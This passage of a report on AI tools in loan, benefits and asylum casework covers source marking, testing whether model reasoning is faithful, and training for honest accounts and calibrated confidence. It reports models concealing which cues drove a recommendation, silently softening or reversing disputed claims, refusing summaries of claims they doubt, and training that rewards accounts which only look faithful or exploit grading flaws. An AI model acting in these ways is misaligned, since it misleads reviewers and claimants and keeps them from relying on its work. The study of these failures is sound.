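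**Marks on individual claims** show a reviewer where to look, but she may not act on them. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 researchers, who each edited model-written text about scientific papers using two interfaces. One had ordinary source citations. The other split the model's answer into claims, matched them with evidence in the papers, and showed which claims had no support and which of the papers' claims the answer had left out.

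Participants trusted the model less after using the detailed interface but relied on its text about as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by length-adjusted edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the participant's version. This measure is imperfect because someone who carefully checks a good paragraph will also leave it unchanged. But participants found the extra information cluttered and were short of time, as a caseworker would be. The interface's marks for omitted claims are still worth copying because ordinary citations can't show what a summary left out.

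**Links to sources** let a reviewer check a statement if she opens them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, links reduced overreliance even though most people never clicked one. People may have taken the presence of a link as a sign of quality, which would be dangerous in an office where the links are bad.

### Showing the evidence beside the answer

People look at evidence far more often when it is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a model's true-or-false verdict, its percentage certainty and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. The model was wrong on half of the claims, and its certainty was high on half. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

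Warren and colleagues also divided the participants into three groups. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a control group read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
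| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they used the verdict, so explanations had no clear benefit or harm, but they did reduce reading. Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies, people clicked external links only 10–28% of the time. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%.

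For the loan officer, this suggests putting the payslip next to the sentence about income instead of behind a link to another system. It doesn't prove that she would make fewer mistakes. Everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so there was no comparison group without it, and participants still used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts. They could also choose "do more research" without penalty, whereas doing more research would take time from an officer with forty files waiting.

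The study also gives a reason to name sources. Warren and colleagues removed the publishers' names from the documents, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Some found a document more credible simply because it contained statistics. A reviewer who sees an extract from a bank statement should be able to tell whether it came from the bank or the applicant.

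### When the link misleads

Many linked passages don't support the statement they are attached to. A reviewer can catch this by reading the passage, but a wrong statement is harder to catch when the passage seems to support it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians judged only 60.6% of the individual sources supportive, and they treated the advice very differently when they judged its sources supportive than when they did not.

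| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking sources was useful overall, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions when its sources supported its answer and 65.8% when they didn't. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, which is a small sample. The experiment also didn't vary the sources at random, so some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Since every physician saw the sources, the rise in accuracy may have come more from the model's answers than from the links.

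The same thing could easily happen with a loan. Suppose a model writes "the applicant has a stable income" and links to six identical payslips. The officer opens them and agrees, but the applicant's employment contract, a few pages later in the file, ends in two months. For important inferences, the screen should therefore also show any evidence in the file against them. Even then, a link doesn't show whether the model really used the payslips.

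### Asylum summaries without links

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum casework is similar to a benefits appeal in that an official reads a long interview and decides whether to believe it. Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Some saved very little time because the summary had no references to show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

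Quality checks gave similar results with and without the tool. But specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so decision-makers never had to catch those errors.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by campaigners at the Open Rights Group, reports from official replies that the tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026 and that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries it generated between then and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so it is hard to know how serious the failures were.

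In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister responsible, Alex Norris, answered a question about these errors by saying that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim. If they do, a summary without references mostly just slows them down. But a busy official who relies on the summary instead has no quick way to see which statements the interview supports. Illingworth points out that claimants can correct the interview record but never see the summary, so they can't help her. Showing claimants the marked statements about them would let them check those statements against what they actually said.

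Summaries like these are spreading to decisions about jobs. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service keeps lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. It now puts a model's summary at the top of each barring referral, according to Illingworth (2026) in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. Nobody has published how often those summaries are accurate.

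### Too many marks, and marks that disappear

Marking every statement equally also fails. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) cites earlier research to warn that too many citations can slow readers down and make their decisions less accurate. In a loan file, for example, a coloured tag on all sixty lines would make the three inferences that matter hard to spot.

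Grouping statements under headings such as "From documents" and "Model estimates" is safer than marking only inferences. If only inferences are marked, one that loses its mark looks exactly like a fact from a document. Within the grouped design, inferences should have the most visible mark, and the interface should show full details when the reviewer asks for them. Text without a known source should go under its own heading, "Source not recorded".

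That heading is also the best protection against copying. When a social worker pastes a draft into the case system, the system cannot identify which words came from Mrs Ellis, the GP or the model. It can at least record the text as pasted, instead of showing it as typed by the social worker. A better option is for the drafting tool to send each statement and its mark to the case system as separate fields, so that nobody has to paste anything. This requires two software suppliers to cooperate, so a council that wants it should put it in both contracts.

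Even if a mark arrives intact, the source it points to may no longer exist. If the council deletes the recording after a month, "12 minutes into the recording" is useless to someone who challenges the assessment a year later. The mark should therefore include the words themselves, or the council should keep the recording for as long as a challenge is possible.

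## Training a model to mark its own inferences faithfully

An "inferred" mark should name the material the model used. Software can confirm that a quoted figure appears on a payslip, but it can't easily tell which parts of the file led a language model to write "stable income". The simplest way to find out is to ask the model, but its answer may be false.

### Why a stated step can be false

Language models often write out reasoning steps before an answer, a practice known as chain of thought. These steps may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though they look like one. A model predicts each word from all the text before it, so its answer can draw on the steps, the original question or both. If the answer draws only on the question, the steps can be wrong without affecting it.

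Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced unfaithful reasoning in very small models. They trained the models on two million sums, each with one intermediate step. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, and then 96, because the numbers wrap round at 97. In some of the steps, the researchers replaced the number with a random one. When few steps were wrong, the models learned to work out the answer from the step. Above a certain error rate, the models learned to calculate the answer directly from the question. They still wrote a step, but changing it hardly affected the answer. Large models also learn from text in which bad explanations accompany correct answers, so they could learn to do the same, although the experiment doesn't prove that they do.

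A model's account of its answer can lack context faithfulness or process faithfulness. An account is context-faithful if the material the model was given supports it, and process-faithful if it matches what produced the answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) counts a step as context-faithful only if every claim in it appears in the given material or follows logically from it.

Suppose a model reads a loan file and writes "Decline. Her debt payments would take 40% of her income, and she missed two card payments last year." Both facts are in the file, so an officer who checks them will find nothing wrong. But the file also contains a note from the branch manager, "I'd pass on this one", and the model recommends approval whenever someone removes that note. The explanation has context faithfulness, but it lacks process faithfulness because it doesn't mention the note that changed the recommendation.

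Conversely, a memo can describe the model's reasoning truthfully but get the file wrong. This happens if the model misreads an income of $4,200 as $2,400 and declines for that reason, and the memo gives the low income as the reason. This error is much easier to catch, since the officer only has to compare the memo with the file.

### Testing a five-step memo

Suppose a model writes this longer memo and recommends "decline":

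1. The applicant earns $4,200 a month.
2. She pays $1,300 a month on existing debts.
3. The new loan would cost about $400 a month.
4. Debt payments would therefore take about 40% of her income.
5. She missed two card payments last year.

A tester can delete one step at a time, give the model the remaining steps and ask for a recommendation again. Necessity is the share of steps whose deletion changes the recommendation. This share can depend heavily on whether the model can still see the file.

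| What the tester deletes | Answer without the file | Answer with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Decline | Decline |
| Step 5 | Approve | Decline |
| Steps 1 to 4 together | Approve | Decline |

Without the file, one of the five single deletions changes the answer, so necessity is 20%. The missed payments clearly matter. The debt burden matters too, but deleting one step at a time doesn't show this. If step 4 is deleted, the model can work it out from steps 1 to 3, and if one of those is deleted, the model can still use step 4. With the file, necessity is zero, because the model can look up whatever the tester removed.

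Sufficiency is the share of steps that lead to the original answer on their own. If the model sees each of the five steps alone and recommends approval every time, rather than its original answer, sufficiency is zero. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) combine the two measures into one score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency). Here the score is 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. A score near 1 means that almost every step matters and almost none leads to the original answer alone.

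These tests measure how the model responds to the text of the memo, which may not be what produced the recommendation. To investigate what did, the lender can remove the missed payments from the file and ask for a new memo. If the model still recommends "decline", it did not need the missed payments to reach that answer.

In a disclosure test, the tester plants a cue and checks whether the memo discloses its influence. For example, the lender could take 100 files for which the model recommended approval and add the manager's note to each. If 30 recommendations switch to "decline" and 12 of those memos mention the note, the disclosure rate is 40%. The tester should also rerun the unchanged files, because a few recommendations may switch by chance. In earlier work cited by Basu and Chakraborty, reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases.

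A model could score perfectly on disclosure by listing everything in the file, so the tester should also count how often the memo cites the note when the note made no difference.

### Steps that make little difference

Basu and Chakraborty ran the deletion and single-step tests on 16 frontier models. The tests required only ordinary paid access to the models and cost about $1–2 per model for each task. The six tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, solving school maths problems and answering medical exam questions.

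| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

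For most of the general-purpose models, including the first three in the table, deleting a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Claude Opus answered 93.4% of 486 medical questions correctly, and deleting a step changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Writing steps can still help a model even when the individual steps don't seem to matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55 percentage points higher on maths when it wrote steps than when it answered directly.

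The low scores partly reflect the design of the test, because the review or question stayed in the prompt. Any capable model can reread "very, very slow" and judge it negative again, whichever reasoning steps are deleted. Basu and Chakraborty also consider whether the models had several independent routes to each answer. They reject this explanation because they calculate that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a review, but the calculation is mistaken, since two routes are enough. If a memo contains two complete arguments for declining, deleting any one step leaves the other argument intact, so necessity is zero.

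Some of the high scores are doubtful too. Reviews have only two possible ratings, so a coin toss would match o4-mini's original answer about half the time. When o4-mini saw the review and one of its own steps, its answer matched the original only 1.6% of the time. It probably often gave no answer that the software could read. If the software counted those cases as changed answers, they would also have inflated o4-mini's necessity score. Basu and Chakraborty had already corrected an error of this kind in the program that read answers about news topics, which lowered Claude Opus's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%.

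Basu and Chakraborty attribute the higher scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They had to classify Grok-4's reasoning mode by its behaviour because its maker, xAI, has not disclosed how it trained the model. However, *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reviews several studies in which rewarding correct answers raised accuracy without making the reasoning faithful. One of these studies, which Basu and Chakraborty also cite, found that such training lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points.

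A lender therefore can't tell from a model's name or type whether its stated reasons are real. The lender can run the deletion test on its own memos, with and without the file, and check that the software reads every answer correctly.

### Steps that the file does not support

Pham and colleagues built GRACE to test whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to the context it was given. Ten models answered questions from supplied passages and wrote out their reasoning. Some questions required combining facts from several encyclopedia articles, and others came from logic and civil service exams. The researchers sorted the errors into eight types, most of which could easily occur in a loan memo. A model might invent savings that appear nowhere in the file, attribute her husband's income to the applicant, say that a payslip is missing when it is there, or report a 9% risk of default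 as "she will default".

People then labelled 2,044 steps from 437 chains of reasoning. The share of unsupported steps ranged from 29% on one set of exam questions to 49% on one set of encyclopedia questions. Larger models generally did better. The three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 23.8% unsupported steps, compared with 43.7% for five smaller ones. These rates are probably higher than normal because the researchers chose cases on which three AI judges had disagreed.

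Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. A lender that checks only the final recommendation would therefore miss many false statements, which could mislead the next person who reads the file.

AI checkers can find some of these errors. The best one tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Its score fell to 72.1 when it had to name the type of error. Describing the error types to the checker helped. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 77.5 with the descriptions and 68.8 without them. An office that uses an AI checker should therefore describe the specific errors it should look for, and still expect it to miss some.

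### When a model disagrees with its source

A model can also misreport a source it has interpreted correctly. Suppose a benefits claimant says a phone mast causes her headaches. The caseworker needs to know that she said so, even if the model classes phone masts as harmless. A summary that omits the claim, or changes "says" to "wrongly believes", would misrepresent her.

To test how faithfully models summarise text, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, 2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of official reports. The documents in each pair were nearly identical, except that one made a claim that models generally accept and the other contradicted it. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise both. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported its document's claim accurately, with or without a separate disclaimer.

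Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with. The smallest gap was 3.8 percentage points. The largest was 32.3, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported 66.7% of the disputed claims faithfully. Larger models often had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap grew from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion. Asking the models to reason first often didn't help, and it increased the larger Llama's gap to 40.7 points.

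The gap includes failures that a caseworker would notice, such as Claude refusing 46.6% of the time on documents about health, science and social groups. It also includes ones she wouldn't, such as one version of Tulu 3 reversing the claim in 46.9% of its summaries of such documents without saying so. When the researchers used 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, they found only two outright reversals in 4,592 responses. But with a plain request to summarise, the seven models they tested were still unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts, mostly because they made the claims sound less certain.

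Few statements in a case file are misinformation. The gap nearly vanished on topics where models had no confident belief, so a summary of someone's rent is unlikely to have this problem. The risk is greater when a claimant describes an unusual illness or makes an implausible-sounding accusation.

Instructing models to be faithful is unreliable. It improved most of the 15 models tested but made 5 worse. The instruction told them to add no opinions, which stopped Gemma 3 12B from using the separate disclaimers that had let it report a claim accurately while disagreeing with it. An office should instead give the model one field for what the source says and another for any concerns about it.

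### Credit scores with known reasons

Credit scoring can avoid some of these difficulties because the model that calculates the score can be separate from the language model that explains it. The lender can then work out what produced the score and check the explanation against that.

Many lenders use logistic regression, a formula that adds up a contribution from each fact about the applicant. If *p* is the chance of default, the formula is

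log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

where *b* is a fixed starting value and each *c* is one fact multiplied by its weight. Suppose the starting value is −3.0, late payments add 0.6, existing debts add 0.3 and income subtracts 0.2. The total is −2.3, which gives a default risk of about 9%. Late payments raised the risk most, so an explanation that blames her income is false. A program can check this without a human reviewer.

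In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models explain such scores. They trained two scoring models on 39,239 LendingClub loans, with 24 facts about each. One was a logistic regression. The other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees, so they used SHAP, a standard method, to estimate how much each fact contributed. Three language models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then listed the most important facts for 500 loans.

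When the prompt included the true ranking, the language models copied it almost perfectly. The only mistake in 3,000 lists was that Claude changed "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in the name of one fact. The models did badly when they had to work out the reasons from the applicant's details and her predicted risk. The table shows the average share of the true top four facts that they identified.

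| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 facts at random would find 16.7% of the right ones on average. Without examples, the language models did little better than that, and sometimes worse. They probably named facts that usually matter in lending instead of those that mattered to this score. A loan officer would have no reason to question such an explanation, because it would sound sensible.

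A lender doesn't need a language model to guess the contributions, even though newer models might guess better. It can calculate them, pass them to the model and ask it only to put them into words. Geng and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They tested ranked lists rather than sentences, so the lender would still have to check that the model's wording doesn't add a cause or reverse the direction of one, for example by saying that a high income increased the risk.

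This approach explains the score, but it doesn't help with a memo in which the language model itself weighs the evidence. For such a memo, the lender needs a model whose own account is more reliable.

### How the training methods work

#### Structured accounts

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, train models to divide their reasoning into labelled sections. The method has two stages.

1. An existing model, Qwen3-8B, solves 10,000 maths problems. For each one it restates the problem, lists the facts, makes a plan, reasons through it, gives an answer and assesses its own work. The researchers discard the wrong answers and train models to imitate the roughly 8,000 solutions that remain.
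2. The models then practise on 2,000 problems, most of which Qwen3-8B had failed. A quarter of the reward depends on the answer being right and a quarter on every section appearing once and in order. Another quarter depends on the reasoning mentioning the earlier sections by name, and the last quarter on how well the model's stated confidence matches the result.

To test disclosure, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that an authoritative professor had given the correct answer. They looked at cases in which a model was wrong without the hint and right with it. On one set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model acknowledged the hint in 95.7% of these cases, compared with 66.0% for a model that had the same amount of training but was rewarded only for correct answers. ReFIne did better on all four test sets at all three model sizes. Part of the gain may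 come from the ReFIne models listing everything in the prompt as a fact, including hints that didn't change the answer.

The method can also reduce accuracy. The larger ReFIne model solved 56.7% of a harder set of competition problems, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary one. The loss was smaller on common-sense questions, at 80.4% compared with 83.1%. A lender would have to decide how many more wrong recommendations it would accept in exchange for more transparent ones.

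#### Rewards for supported steps

Pham and colleagues used GRACE to reward context faithfulness directly. Three AI judges labelled the steps in thousands of reasoning chains as supported or unsupported, and the researchers trained a checker on these labels. They then trained a second model to answer questions, rewarding it for correct answers and for steps the checker accepted. The table shows the average share of steps that an AI judge considered supported.

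| Size of Qwen3 model | Before training | Reward for answers only | Reward for answers and supported steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| 4 billion | 77.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| 8 billion | 78.3% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

Rewarding only the answers made the steps less reliable in two of the three models. Adding the second reward improved both the steps and the answers in all three, so faithfulness doesn't always reduce accuracy. But the gains in the larger models were small, and the judge that produced these figures was one of the three that had labelled the checker's training data, so the models may have learned partly to produce what that judge scores highly. A second judge, from the same family as another of the labellers, gave similar results.

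An office could adapt this method, since it already has files and written decisions. The office would need people to label statements as supported or unsupported, preferably including difficult ones that AI judges disagree on.

#### Rewards for steps that matter

Basu and Chakraborty propose deleting a random step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes, which needs no human labels. They tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 maths problems and report a better average reward than other methods achieved. But they didn't measure necessity again after training, so the trial doesn't establish that the steps came to matter more.

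Rewarding a model for changing its answer when a reason is removed could also teach it to give fragile arguments. A good memo may give two independent reasons to decline, and its recommendation should stay the same if either one is removed.

*CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk. It uses scrambled versions of the reasoning to estimate how much the original steps contributed to the answer. It then ranks only the attempts that reached the correct answer, and gives a larger reward to those whose steps contributed more. A wrong answer therefore never gets this reward, however heavily it depends on its steps. The method needs questions with a known correct answer, so it suits maths much better than loan decisions.

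Another method, GeoFaith, uses signals from inside the model. Lv, Zhao and colleagues describe it in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026). GeoFaith tracks how the model's uncertainty about its answer changes as it reasons, and penalises sudden jumps, frequent reversals and long stretches without progress. It also checks whether the model's final internal state looks typical of sound reasoning. They report more accurate answers than with rewards for correctness alone, and the method needs no labels for individual steps. But they aim for reasoning that is logical, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer, which they distinguish from reasoning that reflects what caused the answer. A model trained with GeoFaith might therefore write a better memo that still omits the manager's note.

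#### Better examples of faithful summaries

Zahraei and colleagues traced much of the silent rewriting to a stage of training in which a model sees pairs of responses and learns to prefer the one marked as better. They think a faithful summary of a disputed claim is marked as the worse response in some pairs because repeating the claim seems harmful. When they rebuilt the pairs to favour faithful summaries and repeated only that stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points. A benefits office could create similar pairs from real claims, including some in which the claimant says something the model is likely to doubt.

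#### Separate confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model to report on its own answers. The model first answers as usual, and is then asked for a confession, a report on whether its answer followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it took a shortcut.

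The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks that could lead it to invent facts, ignore instructions or exploit flaws in its grading. When its answer was faulty, the model often admitted it, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

A lender could ask the model for a confession after every memo: "Which statements does the file not support? Did anything affect your recommendation that the memo leaves out?" This might reveal the manager's note. It wouldn't reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected, such as misreading $4,200 as $2,400.

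### Could training just produce better excuses?

The main objection to these methods is that they may teach a model to write accounts that only look faithful. Training rewards whatever the scorer can detect, and the scorer usually sees only text. For example, the model earns one of ReFIne's rewards if the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appear in its reasoning, whether or not it used those sections.

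A plausible false account could be worse than none. In the experiment with the fictional assistant, adding an explanation made people accept more wrong answers. A false account could also fool an AI monitor. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude to reason before it summarised the disputed documents, Claude argued in 65.1% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it. The reasoning looked responsible, but Claude had judged the source instead of reporting it as asked.

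Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus examine the passages where their models mentioned an earlier section, and it judged that 92–98% of the mentions made real use of that section. This is evidence that the models weren't just mentioning sections without using them, although the judge saw only text.

Their other test is stronger because it changes the reasoning itself. They took problems that the models had solved, multiplied every number in the first three sections of the reasoning by between two and five, and let the models continue from there. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the problems, which shows that those sections affected the answers. The larger models often detected conflicts with the original problem and corrected the numbers. A lender would want a model to do the same when its notes contain a wrong income.

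The test shows that the models use what they write down, but it can't rule out that they also use information they leave out. For example, a model could rely on both its list of facts and the manager's note. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that linking the written reasoning to the model's internal computation is still an open problem.

Confessions instead address the objection by removing the model's reason to hide a fault. This works only if telling the truth is easier for the model than inventing something that satisfies the judge. That seems likely for an obvious shortcut, but less so for a subtle influence that the judge can't detect either.

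The safest course is to keep some tests out of training. If a lender rewards a model for disclosing managers' notes, the model may learn to disclose only those notes. The lender should test it with other cues, such as an earlier refusal by another bank or a remark about the applicant's neighbourhood. It should also judge the model by whether changes to the file change the recommendation, which is harder to fake than a well-written reason.

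### A proposal for training on source marks

The following procedure is a proposal that combines parts of the methods above. None of the studies tested it.

Software should set the marks "stated", "copied" and "calculated", and only the reviewer should be able to use "judged". The remaining items are inferences, and the model's task is to list the passages each one is based on.

1. Collect closed case files, with permission and without personal details, and add invented files in which some passages should clearly affect the memo and others should not.
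2. Have the model write each inference as a separate entry, with the passages it used and an optional comment if it doubts a source.
3. Delete all the listed passages together and have the model write the memo again. If the list is right, the inference should change or disappear.
4. Restore those passages, delete some that the model didn't list, and have it write the memo once more. The inference should stay the same.
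5. Reward the model for passing both tests and for inferences that the listed passages support. Charge it a little for every passage it lists, so that it doesn't list the whole file.

Deleting all the listed passages at once avoids the problem in the five-step memo, where each step about debt seemed unnecessary because the others could replace it. Changing the file and requesting a new memo is also a more direct test of what the model relied on than editing the memo.

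A simple score for the list would be *L* − *U* − 0.05*n*, where *n* is the number of passages listed. *L* is 1 if deleting the listed passages changes the inference and 0 otherwise, and *U* is defined the same way for the unlisted passages.

| What the model lists and uses | *L* | *U* | *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lists six payslips and uses them | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.7 |
| It lists six payslips but relies on an unlisted note from her employer | 0 | 1 | 6 | −1.3 |
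| It lists all 40 passages | 1 | 0 | 40 | −1.0 |
| It lists six payslips but would write the same about anyone | 0 | 0 | 6 | −0.3 |

In the last row, the model still makes the inference after both deletions. It is probably relying on a general assumption, so the entry should go under "Source not recorded" until a person checks it.

The score assesses only the list. People would still have to check whether a sample of the inferences is supported, because a truthful list can accompany a wrong conclusion. A separate reward should cover the quality of the whole memo, or the model could avoid penalties by making no inferences.

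Cost is the main practical obstacle. A model may phrase an inference differently each time it writes a memo, so the trainer would need several versions of each file to tell real changes from chance variation, and a judge to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Most lenders and councils buy their models and couldn't run this training themselves, but they could ask the supplier to run steps 3 and 4 on a few hundred of their files and report how often the lists were right.

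## Showing how sure the model is

An inference can have a good source and still be wrong. A confidence score can warn the reviewer of this only if it is calibrated, so an office has to check that stated confidence matches accuracy before it shows reviewers the score.

### Calibration in a thousand claims

Suppose a benefits office has a model that produces a recommendation for each claim, "entitled" or "not entitled", with a confidence level. Senior adjudicators decide 1,000 of the same claims without seeing the model's output, and the office treats their decisions as correct.

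| Stated confidence | Claims | Model right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 70% | 300 | 204 | 68% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 216 | 72% | 8 points |
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 15 points |

The model is close to calibrated at low confidence and badly overconfident at high confidence. Researchers usually summarize such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of claims in each row. Here it is (200 × 2 + 300 × 2 + 300 × 8 + 200 × 15) / 1,000 = 6.4 percentage points, or 0.064.

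A low calibration error doesn't make a display useful. This model is right on about 70% of claims overall, so if it stated 70% confidence every time, its calibration error would be almost zero, but an adjudicator couldn't tell from it which claims to check. The office therefore also needs to measure how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model in the table scores 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

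The office can fix the calibration error by showing "80%" on the screen whenever the model outputs 95%. This relabelling doesn't raise the AUROC, because the claims stay in the same order.

### Rewarding a model for stating the right number

Language models that write out their reasoning usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

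reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Stating 70% gives the highest expected reward. In general, if the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, leaving *p*², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the best available answer and an honest figure.

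Other rewards can fail on this last point. If training used only the squared penalty, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an answer accurately rated at 70% would lose 0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods had this loophole because they rewarded calibration alone. A logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, leaves the loophole open even if correct answers still earn a point. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer rated at 0%.

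They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including maths, science and trivia.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
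|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always claimed certainty and was right 63% of the time would have an error of 0.37. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty first reduced the error only to 0.34. The new reward reduced it to 0.09, even without that reasoning.

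On unfamiliar questions, the specially trained model's confidence figures were still off by 21 points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers. An office that buys such a model should measure its calibration on the office's own files. The training also needs questions whose answers a person can check, such as whether an employment contract ends within a year.

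### What people do with the figure

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured how much calibration matters to users. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with its confidence labelled high, medium or low, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. In eight puzzles, the label matched the advice, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. In seven, wrong advice had high confidence or right advice had low confidence. The other five were labelled medium.

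Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label suited the advice, but by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant, when it didn't. With misleading labels, people accepted more wrong advice when it was labelled "high" confidence, and those who had started with a wrong answer usually rejected right advice labelled "low".

The 20 points are probably more than a real display could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues counted a label as calibrated only if it suited the particular puzzle, so in those eight puzzles the label revealed whether the advice was right. Even a well-calibrated display can't reveal that for a single file.

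#### Miscalibration is hard to notice

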